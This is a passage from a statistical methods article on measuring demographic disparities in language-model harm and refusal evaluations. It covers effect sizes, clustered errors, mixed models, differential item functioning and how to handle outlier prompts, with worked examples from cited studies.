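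More likely, the second set of figures uses the spread of ratings for single statements, while the first uses the spread of each run's average over four statements. Choi and colleagues list standard deviations between 0.47 and 0.70 for single statements, close to the larger divisors. Averages of four ratings vary less because random variation partly cancels out, and dividing the same gap by a smaller spread gives a larger d.

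An evaluator can therefore raise d by averaging more questions before dividing by the standard deviation. Emotionality as a whole averages 16 statements and has a standard deviation of only 0.20 for Claude in Korean. Its gap of 0.41 points is smaller than the gap for fearfulness, but its d is much larger. The same applies to harm scores that average several prompts or judges.

Dividing the gap by the average standard deviation also changes which result looks most extreme. Choi and colleagues highlight Claude in Korean because it has the highest d. They also list the average standard deviation for every model and language, so readers can multiply it by d to get the gap in points.

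| Model and language | d | Average SD | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Korean | 2.04 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| GPT, English | 1.76 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Claude, Japanese | 1.72 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Gemini, Korean | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek, Japanese | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Claude in Japanese has the largest gap, but Claude in Korean has a higher d because its answers were more consistent. Gemini in Korean also has a higher d than DeepSeek in Japanese, though its gap is little more than half as large.

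The comparison with people has a similar problem. Choi and colleagues report a d of 2.04 for Claude in Korean, five times the 0.41 for Koreans who rated themselves. But the human standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, while the model's measures how much its answers vary between runs of one prompt about an unnamed candidate. If the standard deviation among Koreans were 0.5 points, their gap would be about 0.2 points, and Claude's would be only twice as large. Choi and colleagues caution that the two values don't measure the same psychological phenomenon, and that a narrow range of responses can distort d.

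### Rates and average scores without a divisor

Many evaluations report a difference in its original units, such as the gap between two refusal rates. An extreme prompt in one group then can't change another group's result, as it could on a shared scale, but it can still distort its own group's average.

In OpenAI's name test for GPT-5.5 Instant, the judge directly rates the difference between the two answers, so there are no separate harm scores to subtract. The same average rating could result from slight differences on most prompts or serious differences on a few, so readers need the spread of ratings across prompts to tell which.

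For yes/no outcomes, the rate determines the standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ if a model refuses a share $p$ of prompts. Two groups with different refusal rates therefore have different standard deviations, which violates the equal-variance assumption, unless the rates add up to 100%. Suppose one pair of groups has refusal rates of 1% and 3%, and another has 49% and 51%. Both gaps are two percentage points, but Cohen's d is 0.14 for the first pair and 0.04 for the second. Dividing by the standard deviation makes sense if tripling a rare harm matters more than slightly increasing a common one, but the raw gap is the better measure if each additional refusal matters equally.

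Evaluators also use the same name for different scales. Bhatnagar (2026), in *Safety Alignment Illusion*, tests ten models for stereotypes about Indian social groups in six languages. For four of the models, she reports what she calls a WEAT score, but it is a difference between two cosine similarities that is not divided by a standard deviation. She treats 0.10 as extreme bias, though it would be negligible on the original WEAT scale.

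For the other six models, she measures how much the model favours a stereotype over its opposite. She changes negative differences to zero before averaging, so that preferences for the opposite can't cancel out stereotypes. As a result, the average depends on the spread of the differences, even though she never divides by it. If the differences were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3, the model would have no overall preference for stereotypes, but the average after zeroing would be 1.2, which her scale classes as moderate bias.

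This step may explain a contradiction in her results. English has the third-highest bias of the six languages by the adjusted average (1.40), but significantly less bias than each of the other five by rank tests on the individual scores.

### The scale and the standard error

An evaluator can use a standard deviation as a scale, to express the size of a disparity relative to the ordinary variation in scores, or to calculate a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average. With more prompts, the standard error shrinks, while the standard deviation approaches a fixed value.

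Suppose the paired differences have a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 10. If the number of prompts increases from 100 to 10,000, the standardised disparity stays at 0.2, but the standard error falls from 1 to 0.1 and the t statistic rises from 2 to 20. The larger t means there is stronger evidence for a disparity of the same size.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) give an example from tests of ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% of 1,257 coding tasks and about 84% of 6,768 reasoning tasks right, a difference with a t statistic of 27.3. They point out that with so many answers, a much smaller difference would also have been significant.

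WEAT divides by the combined standard deviation to calculate its effect size, but not its p-value. For the p-value, it repeatedly reassigns the target words to two groups at random and checks how often the difference between the groups, without dividing it, is larger than the one observed. The effect size's ceiling of 2 therefore doesn't affect the p-value.

An evaluator can use one standard deviation to scale a disparity and another to compute its standard error. Reporting a group's disparity in its original units, or on a scale shared by all groups, is consistent with computing its standard error from that group's prompts alone.

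### Clustered errors and the effective sample size

The usual standard error and the sign-flipping test both assume that the values are independent. Results from repeated runs or variations of one scenario are not independent, because if the scenario strongly affects the model's output, it affects all of them.

A clustered standard error allows for this. For paired differences, the evaluator subtracts the overall mean from each value, adds up the results within each scenario, and squares each scenario's total. The evaluator then adds up these squares, takes the square root, and divides it by the number of values to get the standard error. If the runs of a scenario all deviate in the same direction, their total is large, which makes the standard error larger.

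The effective sample size expresses the same idea as a number of independent values. If $N$ values come in clusters of $m$, and two values from the same cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

In the dispatch audit, each model judged five scenarios about religious appearance in each language, with 30 runs of each version. If the paired differences within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the 150 pairs would provide about as much information as ten independent pairs.

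Clustering also matters within a single scenario. Guey and colleagues calculated that 30 runs per version would give them an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.74. Three runs with the same stock phrases probably gave mostly the same answer. If they always did, each version would have only ten independent runs, and the smallest d detectable with the same probability would be about 1.3.

A clustered standard error doesn't require groups to have equal variances. If the evaluator calculates it from one group's paired differences, the other groups don't affect it. But it is reliable only with a fairly large number of clusters, and five scenarios are too few.

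Anthropic set out large-sample standard errors for AI evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). The talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness* calls that approach statistically correct but short-sighted, and recommends generalised linear models, a long-established family of methods that can handle yes/no answers and ratings directly. In a similar objection, Luettgau and colleagues argue that large-sample methods need at least 20 to 30 values per group, which evaluators often can't afford when one task costs hundreds of dollars to run. They also object that t-tests assume equal variances, which is true of Student's test but not of Welch's.

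### Models that treat prompts as a sample

A mixed model estimates the effects of interest together with the variation between prompts. It treats the prompts as a sample from a larger population and assumes their effects follow a distribution, usually a bell curve. Bhatnagar used one because scores for the same prompt across all six languages are not independent.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to such models, NIST AI 800-3. Its summary, NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark from its performance on all similar questions. Evaluators often confuse the two. Estimates of performance on all similar questions are less certain because they also depend on which questions the benchmark includes. They are usually the relevant ones for a harm evaluation, since users will not send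 the evaluator's exact prompts.

NIST fitted mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, splitting the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has questions about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", where the task is to judge whether an argument is valid. Answers to each "Penguins" question were more consistent than answers to each "Formal Fallacies" question, but results varied more from one "Penguins" question to another.

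For yes/no scores, this opposite pattern follows mathematically from the average score. If a single language model gets 83% right, the total variance is fixed at $0.83 \times 0.17 \approx 0.14$, so more variation between questions means less variation within them. Two demographic groups with the same refusal rate could differ in the same way. A model might always refuse certain prompts about one group but occasionally refuse any prompt about the other.

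NIST's results also show that groups of questions can have nearly the same median difficulty but different spreads. This was true of three groups in GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, which were based on labels from the question writers. Estimated difficulty varied most among the "undergrad – hard" questions, less among the "grad – hard" ones, and least among the "expert" ones. A model with a single variance for all questions would not capture this difference.

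HiBayES, from the UK AI Security Institute, does use a single variance in its published example. The example covers 165 tasks for AI agents, which the language models attempted about ten times each. Most tasks had a success rate near 0 or 1. Luettgau and colleagues therefore gave each combination of task and test conditions its own success probability $\theta$, drawn from a distribution with mean $p$ and variance

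$$\operatorname{Var}(\theta) = \frac{p(1-p)}{1+\varphi}.$$

The mean $p$ depends on the language model, the task's difficulty, the amount of reasoning allowed, and an effect for the individual task. The task effects share one standard deviation, $\sigma_{\text{task}}$, and $\varphi$ is also the same for all tasks. The spread can therefore change with $p$, but two sets of tasks with the same $p$ must have the same spread.

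If an evaluator used the same structure for demographic groups, the estimated spread would fall between the groups' actual spreads. The results would tend to look too certain for a group with widely varying prompts and too uncertain for a group with similar prompts. Giving each group its own variance in the model avoids this, but the analyst has to specify those variances.

Partial pooling poses a more serious risk for large disparities. It moves each group's estimate towards the average of all groups, which makes estimates from small groups more stable. How far the estimates move depends on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the true group values around that average. HiBayES estimates $\sigma$ from the data, but starts from the assumption that it is small. For differences between domains such as coding and reasoning, the assumed value is around 0.1 or less in log-odds, the logarithm of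 the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.

Suppose an evaluator applied that assumption to refusals, and one group had a refusal rate of 20% on 20 prompts. The standard error in log-odds would be $1/\sqrt{20 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 0.56$. With $\sigma$ at 0.1, the group's estimate would keep a share of

$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.56^2} \approx 0.03$$

of its distance from the average. The model would remove about 97% of the apparent disparity. With 1,000 prompts, the group would keep about 62%.

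This resembles a shared median clipping a real disparity, because in both cases the other groups affect how large a difference one group can show. But partial pooling has no fixed cap, and enough data can overcome its effect. In the coding and reasoning example, thousands of answers kept the estimates at 47% and 84% despite the starting assumption. Luettgau and colleagues developed the method for tests of ability and did not try it on demographic disparities, where groups are often much smaller.

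## Telling a larger disparity from a wider spread or a few extreme prompts

An audit can find an average disparity of 2 points for different reasons. Most prompts may have scored slightly worse because they signalled the group. The group's scores may have varied more in both directions, leaving an average that differs from zero by chance. Or a few prompts may have scored very badly while the rest showed no difference. A reader can't identify the pattern from a standardised disparity, because it combines the average and the spread in one number.

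### Three patterns with the same average

Each of these lists has ten paired differences with a mean of 2.

| Pattern | Paired differences | Median | Standard deviation | Mean with one prompt left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady shift | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| Wide spread | −18, −13, −8, −3, 1, 3, 7, 12, 17, 22 | 2 | 12.9 | −0.2 to 4.2 |
| Extreme prompt | 0 (nine times), 20 | 0 | 6.3 | 0 to 2.2 |

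The mean and median differ only in the list with the extreme prompt, so comparing them identifies that list. The lists with the steady shift and the wide spread have the same median, but their standard deviations differ by a factor of about 19. The mean of 2 in the second list, which has the wide spread, is only half a standard error from zero, so that list is hardly evidence of a disparity.

Leaving out one prompt at a time and recalculating the mean shows how many prompts the result depends on. In the steady shift, removing any one prompt changes the mean little. In the wide spread, removing the 22 makes the mean slightly negative, while removing the −18 instead doubles the original mean. In the last list, removing the 20 eliminates the disparity.

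This check works less well with two extreme prompts. If the last list had eight 0s and two 10s, leaving out either 10 would still give a mean of 1.1. Statisticians call this masking, because each outlier helps to hide the other. The median would still be 0, but it would also be 0 with four extreme prompts, and it doesn't show how harmful they are.

### Averages of absolute differences

Averaging absolute differences, as in the dispatch audit, makes a wide spread look like a disparity. The mean absolute difference is 2 for the steady shift and 10.4 for the wide spread.

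Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked five models to explain decisions already made about people, such as rejecting a job application, in 80 scenarios. Each scenario had two versions, with names that signalled different groups. Veldanda compared the resulting 400 pairs of explanations on eight measures, including length, sentiment and reading level. The mean absolute difference in length between paired explanations was 29.9 words, and the median was 13.5.

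An average absolute difference of 29.9 words may not reflect a large disparity between groups, because even differences that follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$ have a mean absolute value of about $0.8\sigma$. The study has no pairs in which both names signal the same group, so readers can't tell how much of the 29.9 words is ordinary variation.

The effect sizes don't help. Veldanda divides the mean absolute difference by the standard deviation of the absolute differences, which gives 0.46 for length and 0.86 for reading level. For normally distributed noise, this ratio is 1.32 however large the noise is. A few extreme pairs lower the ratio because they raise the standard deviation more than the mean. The low value for length therefore probably reflects extreme pairs rather than a small disparity.

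The significance test has a similar flaw. It checks whether the median absolute difference is above zero, but an absolute difference is zero only when both explanations have exactly the same score. If no pair matches exactly, the test gives its minimum p-value, about $1.4 \times 10^{-67}$ for 400 pairs, however small the differences are. The lowest p-values in the study, $2.7 \times 10^{-67}$ after a correction for multiple tests, are about what this minimum would produce.

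Veldanda also reports signed differences, which are more informative. Explanations for women were 17.3 words longer on average than those for men, and explanations for Muslims were 14.2 words shorter than those for Christians. For race and age, the average difference was within three words of zero. Only the gender difference in length was statistically significant.

Extreme pairs account for much of the rest. For normally distributed noise, the median absolute difference is about 85% of the mean, but here it is 45%. One model, Qwen3 32B, had a mean absolute difference of 74 words and contributed half of the overall average, although each model supplied a fifth of the pairs. It sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for the other.

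Martorell and colleagues handle absolute values more carefully. Their benchmark, PowerBench, includes requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, and they swapped the nationalities of the user and the person affected. For each model, they counted the prompts on which the swap changed the verdict towards refusal ($b$) or away from it ($c$), and calculated

$$\frac{b-c}{b+c}.$$

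Models can be biased in opposite directions, so Martorell and colleagues took the absolute value of each model's bias. But even if each changed verdict is equally likely to go either way, this value averages 0.25 with ten changes and 0.08 with 100. They therefore subtracted the value expected by chance. After this correction, swapping the American and Chinese sides in requests that shift power gave a bias of 0.14 across 24 models. As a check, they swapped two neutral countries and got −0.004.

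The gap between a model's highest and lowest refusal rates has the same problem. Suppose a model's true refusal rate is the same in all eight benchmark languages, and each measured rate has the same standard error. The measured gap would still average about 2.8 standard errors, and it would grow with more languages.

PowerBench found real differences between languages, but each model had its own pattern, so the differences largely cancelled in the average across models. A signed average would suggest that language hardly matters, which is misleading for someone who uses only one model.

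### Groups that received different prompts

The choice of prompts may also produce a difference that looks like a steady shift. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models to judge applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed only in the applicant's name. In the main hiring test, they put each of twelve applications under 40 different names, so every group appeared on the same applications. None of their 36 planned comparisons across all three areas was significant after correction for multiple tests.

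A smaller test of whether the wording of the instruction mattered was flawed because it used only some combinations of names and applications, and the schedule for choosing them happened to give Black names weaker applications. Under the original wording, these applications averaged 2.96 out of 5, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. With one of the new wordings, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations lower than White applicants.

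Vohra and Ravikiran estimated the effect of the new wording on applications that both groups shared and got −0.01. When they repeated the test with an equal number of names from each group on every application, they got +0.01. Neither a median nor a separate scale for each group would reliably catch this error, because the weaker applications lower a group's typical score. Subtracting the score of the same application under another name does catch it, but this isn't possible in benchmarks without pairs, such as BOLD.

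Vohra and Ravikiran also left out each name and each application in turn, and no main result moved by more than 0.02. This makes a large outlier unlikely. But the hiring ratings favoured Black applicants by only 0.04 standard deviations, so if the 0.02 is also in standard deviations, one name or application could account for up to half of that gap.

Another check was to plant artificial disparities in the triage rankings and see whether the analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but its estimates for 0.05 and 0.10 were indistinguishable from zero. An evaluator could plant a wide spread or a single extreme answer in the same way to learn which patterns a metric detects.

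### When a wider spread is itself unfair

Two groups with the same average harm score can face different risks. Suppose harm scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 in both groups, and any answer above 50 is dangerous. About one answer in a billion is dangerous in a group with a standard deviation of 5, compared with about one in 44 in a group with a standard deviation of 15.

Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025) call this stability harm in *mFARM*. They built two tests from hospital records, one on whether a patient needs immediate emergency care and one on whether to prescribe opioids. Each patient's case had a baseline version with no race or gender, plus twelve versions that combined four racial groups with three gender categories. The score was the probability the model assigned to its recommendation.

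They illustrate the problem with eight patients whose cases are clinically identical:

| | Predicted probabilities | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.72, 0.68, 0.71, 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.0003 |
| Group B | 0.95, 0.45, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.068 |

(The paper gives 0.0608 for the last figure, but the listed probabilities give 0.068.) Comparing averages shows no disparity, even though the model's output for a patient in group B is nearly arbitrary.

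To compare the spreads, mFARM first uses Levene's test, which measures how far each value lies from its group's centre and checks whether the average distance differs between groups. If the result isn't significant, the model gets a perfect score of 1. Otherwise, mFARM compares the groups in pairs. If $R$ is the ratio of two groups' variances, the size of the disparity is

$$E = \frac{|R-1|}{R+1}.$$

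This value is 0 when the variances are equal, 0.33 when one variance is double the other, and 0.99 in the example. The model's score is 1 minus the average of these values, with non-significant comparisons counted as zero.

With full medical information, all four models scored 1.00 on both tasks. When the prompt contained only the patient's age and main complaint, BioLlama's score fell to 0.358, while the other three scored between 0.83 and 0.97. If all of BioLlama's comparisons had been equally uneven, a score of 0.358 would mean that one variance in each was about 4.6 times the other.

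These variances are hard to interpret because they include real differences between patients. A model that separates urgent from minor cases more sharply in one group will have a higher variance there, which may be desirable. The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because Levene's test treats the groups as separate samples even though they contain the same patients, which makes it less likely to detect unequal spreads. Measuring the spread of the paired differences from the baseline would avoid both problems.

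Another mFARM measure does compare scores with the baseline, but it takes the absolute difference, which grows with either a shift or a wider spread. On the emergency task, BioMistral scored 0.18 on that measure, 0.27 on average differences and 1.00 on variance. This looks more like a shift than instability, although mFARM classes the absolute difference as a measure of stability.

*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) tests separately for a shift in a model's errors and a wider spread of errors, where an error is the model's prediction minus the right answer. Debelak gives the example of automated essay grading, where a model may mark every non-native speaker down, which is bias, or grade some accurately and others arbitrarily, which is variance.

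FairTree sorts the errors by a characteristic such as age, subtracts the overall mean from each, and keeps a running total. If errors don't depend on age, the total wanders around zero. If the model marks older people down, the total drifts away and then returns. With $R_{(i)}$ as the $i$th error in order and $\hat\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the errors, the test statistic is

$$S = \max_k \left|\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(R_{(i)} - \bar R\right)\right|.$$

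A value above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level. To test for a difference in variance, FairTree repeats the procedure with squared errors. If it has already found a shift in the mean, it first subtracts each side's mean from that side's errors. Otherwise a small group with a shifted mean could appear to have a wider spread, because the overall mean lies closer to the larger group's mean.

Debelak simulated 500 essays in two equal groups. This version of FairTree correctly identified bias alone in 89% of runs, variance alone in 83%, and both together in 80%. In a separate simulation with a moderate bias, it detected the difference in 91% of runs when the minority group had 100 essays, but in only 32% when that group had 50.

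A second version, based on shuffling the group labels, correctly identified bias in only 47% of runs. To choose between bias and variance, it checks which differs more between the groups, but the two are in different units. If the groups differ by 0.4 in bias and 0.2 in variance, it picks bias. If we multiply all grades by 10, the differences become 4 and 20, and it picks variance.

Neither version has a category for a few extreme prompts, and the running total can miss a single one. Suppose all errors are zero except one of size $M$. The standard deviation is then about $M/\sqrt{n}$, so the divisor $\hat\sigma\sqrt{n}$ is about $M$. The running total can't exceed $M$, so $S$ stays below 1 however large $M$ is. The same applies to squared errors.

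FairTree can also attribute a difference to the wrong characteristic, much as the hiring audit's side test did. In one simulation, the model penalised essays on one topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The running-total version detected a difference in every run but identified the correct cause in only 66%. An evaluator could apply FairTree to paired differences instead of errors, but Debelak did not test it on harm scores.

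*Prompt Fairness* uses entropy to measure the spread of answers that aren't numbers. Entropy is zero if a model always gives the same answer and highest if all answers are equally common. The researchers had one language model rewrite questions about people's incomes in the style of White or Black men or women, then measured the entropy of another model's answers to the rewrites.

| Style of the prompt | Accuracy | Variability of answers |
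|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| White men | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Black women | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Black men | 0.75 | 0.09 |

Prompts in the style of Black women got the least accurate and most variable answers. Variability was also highest for this group on BOLD prompts, at 0.69, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for the others. But a language model rewrote the prompts, and it may have imitated Black women less faithfully or consistently. Part of the extra variation could come from the prompts themselves.

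The study separately measured the distance between the groups' answer distributions. It reached 0.28, and fell to at most 0.22 after the researchers removed demographic cues from the prompts and combined several answers. Unlike trimming, which makes only the evaluator's figures more consistent, combining answers can make a system more consistent for its users.

### Why a prompt is extreme

A prompt may have an extreme score because of a measurement error, because it works differently for one group, or because the model is seriously harmful in rare cases. Qwen3's very short explanations may be measurement errors. Veldanda limited each response to 512 tokens (pieces of words) and removed any working notes before counting the words. If the notes used most of the limit, little room would be left for the explanation. That might happen by chance with one name and not the other.

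Educational testing has well-established methods for finding questions that work differently for one group. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able people from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, a maths question about cricket may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, emphasise that DIF isn't the same as a difference in average results. If one group knows more algebra, it will do better on every algebra question, even if none of them has DIF.

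A simple model of a test is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta + d_j + \delta_j,$$

where $P$ is a person's chance of answering item $j$ correctly, $\theta$ is their ability, and $d_j$ is how easy the item is. The DIF effect $\delta_j$ applies only to members of the group under study, and is zero for a sound item.

Analysts can't observe ability directly, so they must estimate it from the same items, some of which may have DIF. If we add 0.8 to the ability of everyone in the group and subtract 0.8 from every $\delta_j$, no probability changes. We therefore can't tell from the answers alone whether the group is more able or the items are easier for it.

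### Anchor items and robust scaling

The usual solution is to choose anchor items, which the analyst assumes have no DIF, and set their DIF effects to zero. This fixes the zero point for measuring ability. Wallin and Huang use a five-item test, in which only the last two items have DIF, to show what can go wrong. The third row of this table adds the result of setting the average DIF effect to zero.

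| How the analyst sets the zero point | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Item 5 as the anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Average effect is zero | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.28 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Median effect is zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

With item 5 as the anchor, the three sound items appear to have large differential item functioning (DIF) effects and the worst item appears to have none. Psychologists say the faulty item has contaminated the common scale. Their "scale" is the zero point and unit for measuring ability, not a divisor for differences, but the problem is similar to one extreme prompt changing every group's standardised disparity.

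Analysts often remove suspicious anchor items and repeat the analysis. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, warn that this can fail through masking, or through swamping, where faulty items make sound ones look faulty. Their method needs no anchors. It chooses the zero point that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects, which in this simple model means setting the median effect to zero.

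Chen and colleagues show that this gives the right answer if more than half of the items are sound, but it can fail otherwise. If item 3 had a true effect of 0.5, the median would be 0.5, and the estimated effects would be −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The two sound items would look like the worst ones. A shared median for paired differences has a similar weakness, because it depends on whichever groups supply most of the prompts.

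Robust scaling applies the same idea to the zero point and the unit. Wallin and Huang describe a 2024 method by Peter Halpin that treats items with DIF as outliers and limits their influence on the common scale. This differs from trimming because items 4 and 5 in the last row of the table don't affect the zero point, but their effects still appear at full size, whereas an M-statistic would cap extreme values.

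### What outlier prompts turned out to be

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied DIF analysis to 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages. They treated language models as test takers and safe refusals as correct answers, and collected 1.9 million responses from 61 combinations of model and settings. For each prompt in each language, they estimated how much harder it was for models to respond safely than to the same prompt in English, after allowing for the model's general safety and the language's general difficulty.

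They chose 40 anchor prompts that seemed to work alike in all languages, but allowed even these to differ slightly. For the other prompts, they assumed that most effects were close to zero and a few might be large. This let real outliers stand out without a fixed cap.

Chance can't explain most of the effects. When the researchers split the data in half, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90. They then examined several possible causes of the largest effects:

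- **Mistranslation.** Six of the most extreme prompts had severe translation errors. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Models presumably answered because the new request was harmless, while the benchmark still expected a refusal.
- **Cultural differences.** Native speakers examined 30 extreme prompts with perfect translations. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as references to American racial slurs or the FBI. With so few prompts, the researchers call this a plausible factor, not a confirmed one.
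- **Disagreement between judges.** Three AI judges disagreed on whether the answer was safe for 17.7% of the 100 most extreme prompts, compared with 9.8% of the rest. But across all prompts the link was negligible, and the researchers conclude that disagreement between judges does not explain the effects well.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in effects across all prompts. Extreme results can therefore have different causes from ordinary variation, and an analysis of the whole dataset may miss those causes. The other 18 well-translated prompts had no cultural explanation, and some may show real weaknesses in the models.

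This study compared languages, not demographic groups. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies DIF to groups of AI models. On HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, the average pass rate was 78% for 48 closed models and 51% for 33 models with mostly open weights. This gap alone is not evidence of DIF. To test for DIF, the paper matches models on their estimated ability to refuse, then checks whether particular items still favour one group.

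DIF methods need some care in a demographic evaluation because its aims differ from those of educational testing. There, a difference in average ability is a fact about the test takers, and an item with DIF may be a fault in the test. In a harm evaluation, the average difference is itself the disparity. If a model treated one group worse by the same amount on every prompt, a DIF analysis could attribute this to the group's overall level and flag no prompts. A prompt that it does flag may show the most serious harm in the dataset rather than a fault in the test.

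Wallin and Huang say that a DIF statistic alone can't determine what to do with an item, even in education. Removing the item may eliminate a source of bias, but the test then covers less. In a harm evaluation, it makes sense to remove the "warm a car" prompt because it no longer tests what it should, but removing a correctly translated prompt because a model gave a dangerous answer would defeat the purpose of the test.

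### Harmless on 99 prompts and dangerous on one

An extreme answer from a language model comes from the same model as all the others, and a user could receive it. Limiting the influence of outliers makes more sense when they are contamination from another source, as in Huber's work.

Suppose 99 of a group's 100 paired differences are small (33 each of −1, 0 and 1), and the other is 100 because the model gave a dangerous answer only when the prompt signalled the group.

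| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1 |
| Median | 0 |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | 0.1 |
| Mean after trimming at three times the group's median absolute difference | 0.03 |
| Largest difference | 100 |

Only the last row clearly shows the danger. The group M-statistic does no better than a shared median because the outlier is within the group. A group scale preserves a disparity that affects most of a group's prompts but treats a rare one as an outlier.

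The raw mean is barely better as evidence. Its p-value under the sign-flipping test is about 0.27 because the total depends mostly on the sign of one difference. This high p-value is appropriate, since a single prompt provides little evidence about the average effect over all prompts, though it may still be important.

It is reasonable to distrust a result that depends on a few extreme scores. If a judge wrongly gives the highest harm score to one answer in 200, an evaluation with 100 pairs (200 answers) will contain one such error on average. Trimming would limit the error's effect on the result, but it would also limit the effect of an answer that really is dangerous. Someone could tell the two apart by reading the answer.

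If the answer is dangerous, the evaluator can run both versions of the prompt again. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer in 10 of 30 new runs with the demographic signal, and in none of 30 without it. A split this uneven would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.0004. The runs must be new because the evaluator chose this prompt for its extreme result.

Repeated runs would show that the model treats the group worse on this prompt, but not how common such prompts are. To estimate that, the evaluator needs more prompts and can count those where only one version gets a dangerous answer. If this happens on 1% of prompts, 500 prompts will contain about five cases. If the version with the signal gets the dangerous answer in all five, the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. Each case counts once, so an extreme score can't inflate the result and no cap is necessary.

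## When group-wise scoring is needed

Counting dangerous answers needs no scale. Most harm scores are graded, though, and an evaluator who wants to trim or standardise them must decide which prompts the scale comes from. The argument for using only one group's own prompts has four premises:

1. The evaluator wants to make a claim about that particular group.
2. The groups' paired differences have different spreads.
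3. A shared scale would therefore let other groups' prompts change this group's score.
4. The group has enough prompts to estimate its own scale.

If any of these is false, a shared scale or no scale at all is usually better.

### Claims about one group

An evaluation that only tests whether the model treats anyone differently can use either a pooled or a group-specific scale. But for a claim about a particular subgroup, such as "the model treats older users worse", Fan and Small require the scores to come from that subgroup alone.

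A scale shared across groups is better when an evaluator combines several kinds of harm into one number. Refusals and stereotype ratings need separate scales, but each scale should be the same for every group. Otherwise the same increase in refusals would add more to one group's total than to another's.

### Whether the spreads really differ

In small samples, equal spreads often look unequal. Suppose two groups have ten prompts each and their differences follow the same bell curve. The ratio of their standard deviations will fall between 0.5 and 2 in 95% of cases, so a ratio of 1.8 is weak evidence that the true spreads differ. With 200 prompts each, the range is 0.87 to 1.15.

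Using group scales only when a test finds a significant difference in spread is unreliable for small groups. The test has little power there, so it would often lead to a shared scale even when the spreads differ. For the similar choice between Student's and Welch's t-tests, Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) recommend Welch's test by default because it controls false positives better when variances differ and loses little when they are equal.

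Group scales may be a reasonable default for the same reason. They reduced power only slightly in Fan and Small's simulation with equal spreads, but that simulation had 250 pairs per group, so the loss could be larger in a small audit.

### Whether other groups' prompts change the result

A shared divisor always brings other groups' variation into a group's score, while a shared cap matters only if it changes how much some differences count. The evaluator can check whether it does by leaving out one group at a time and recalculating the scale.

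Leaving out group C raises group D's trimmed mean from 1.8 to 10.4, so group D needs its own scale. Leaving out group B, which had the single 60, does not change group A's trimmed mean of 2.5, because all of A's differences are below the cap either way. The shared median therefore does not distort group A's result.

### How many prompts a group needs

For normally distributed data from $n$ prompts, the relative standard error of a standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$. The group M-statistic uses the median absolute difference, whose relative standard error is roughly $1.17/\sqrt{n}$ if the differences are centred on zero.

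| Prompts in the group | Error of the standard deviation | Error of the median absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 37% |
| 20 | 16% | 26% |
| 50 | 10% | 16% |
| 200 | 5% | 8% |

The median requires nearly three times as many prompts as the standard deviation for the same precision. With heavy tails, the standard deviation can require more, because extreme values make it erratic.

Capping still works fairly well with errors of this size. If the median is 26% too low, a cap of three medians will trim about 13% of normally distributed differences instead of 4%. When the differences are centred near zero, the extra trimming hardly changes the mean because it affects both sides equally.

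Errors in estimating a standard deviation matter more when it is used as a divisor. With ten prompts per group, about one group in twenty will have a sample standard deviation below 61% of its true value, which raises its standardised disparity by at least 64%. An audit of twenty small groups could easily single out a group just because its prompts happened to give similar results.

Picking out the most extreme groups adds to the uncertainty caused by small groups, which are more likely to come out best or worst by chance. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, compare how well models' explanations match human ones for hate speech about eight groups. They report the gap between the best and worst groups and a Cohen's d based on those two groups' variances, and they caution that small groups make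 both figures less certain.

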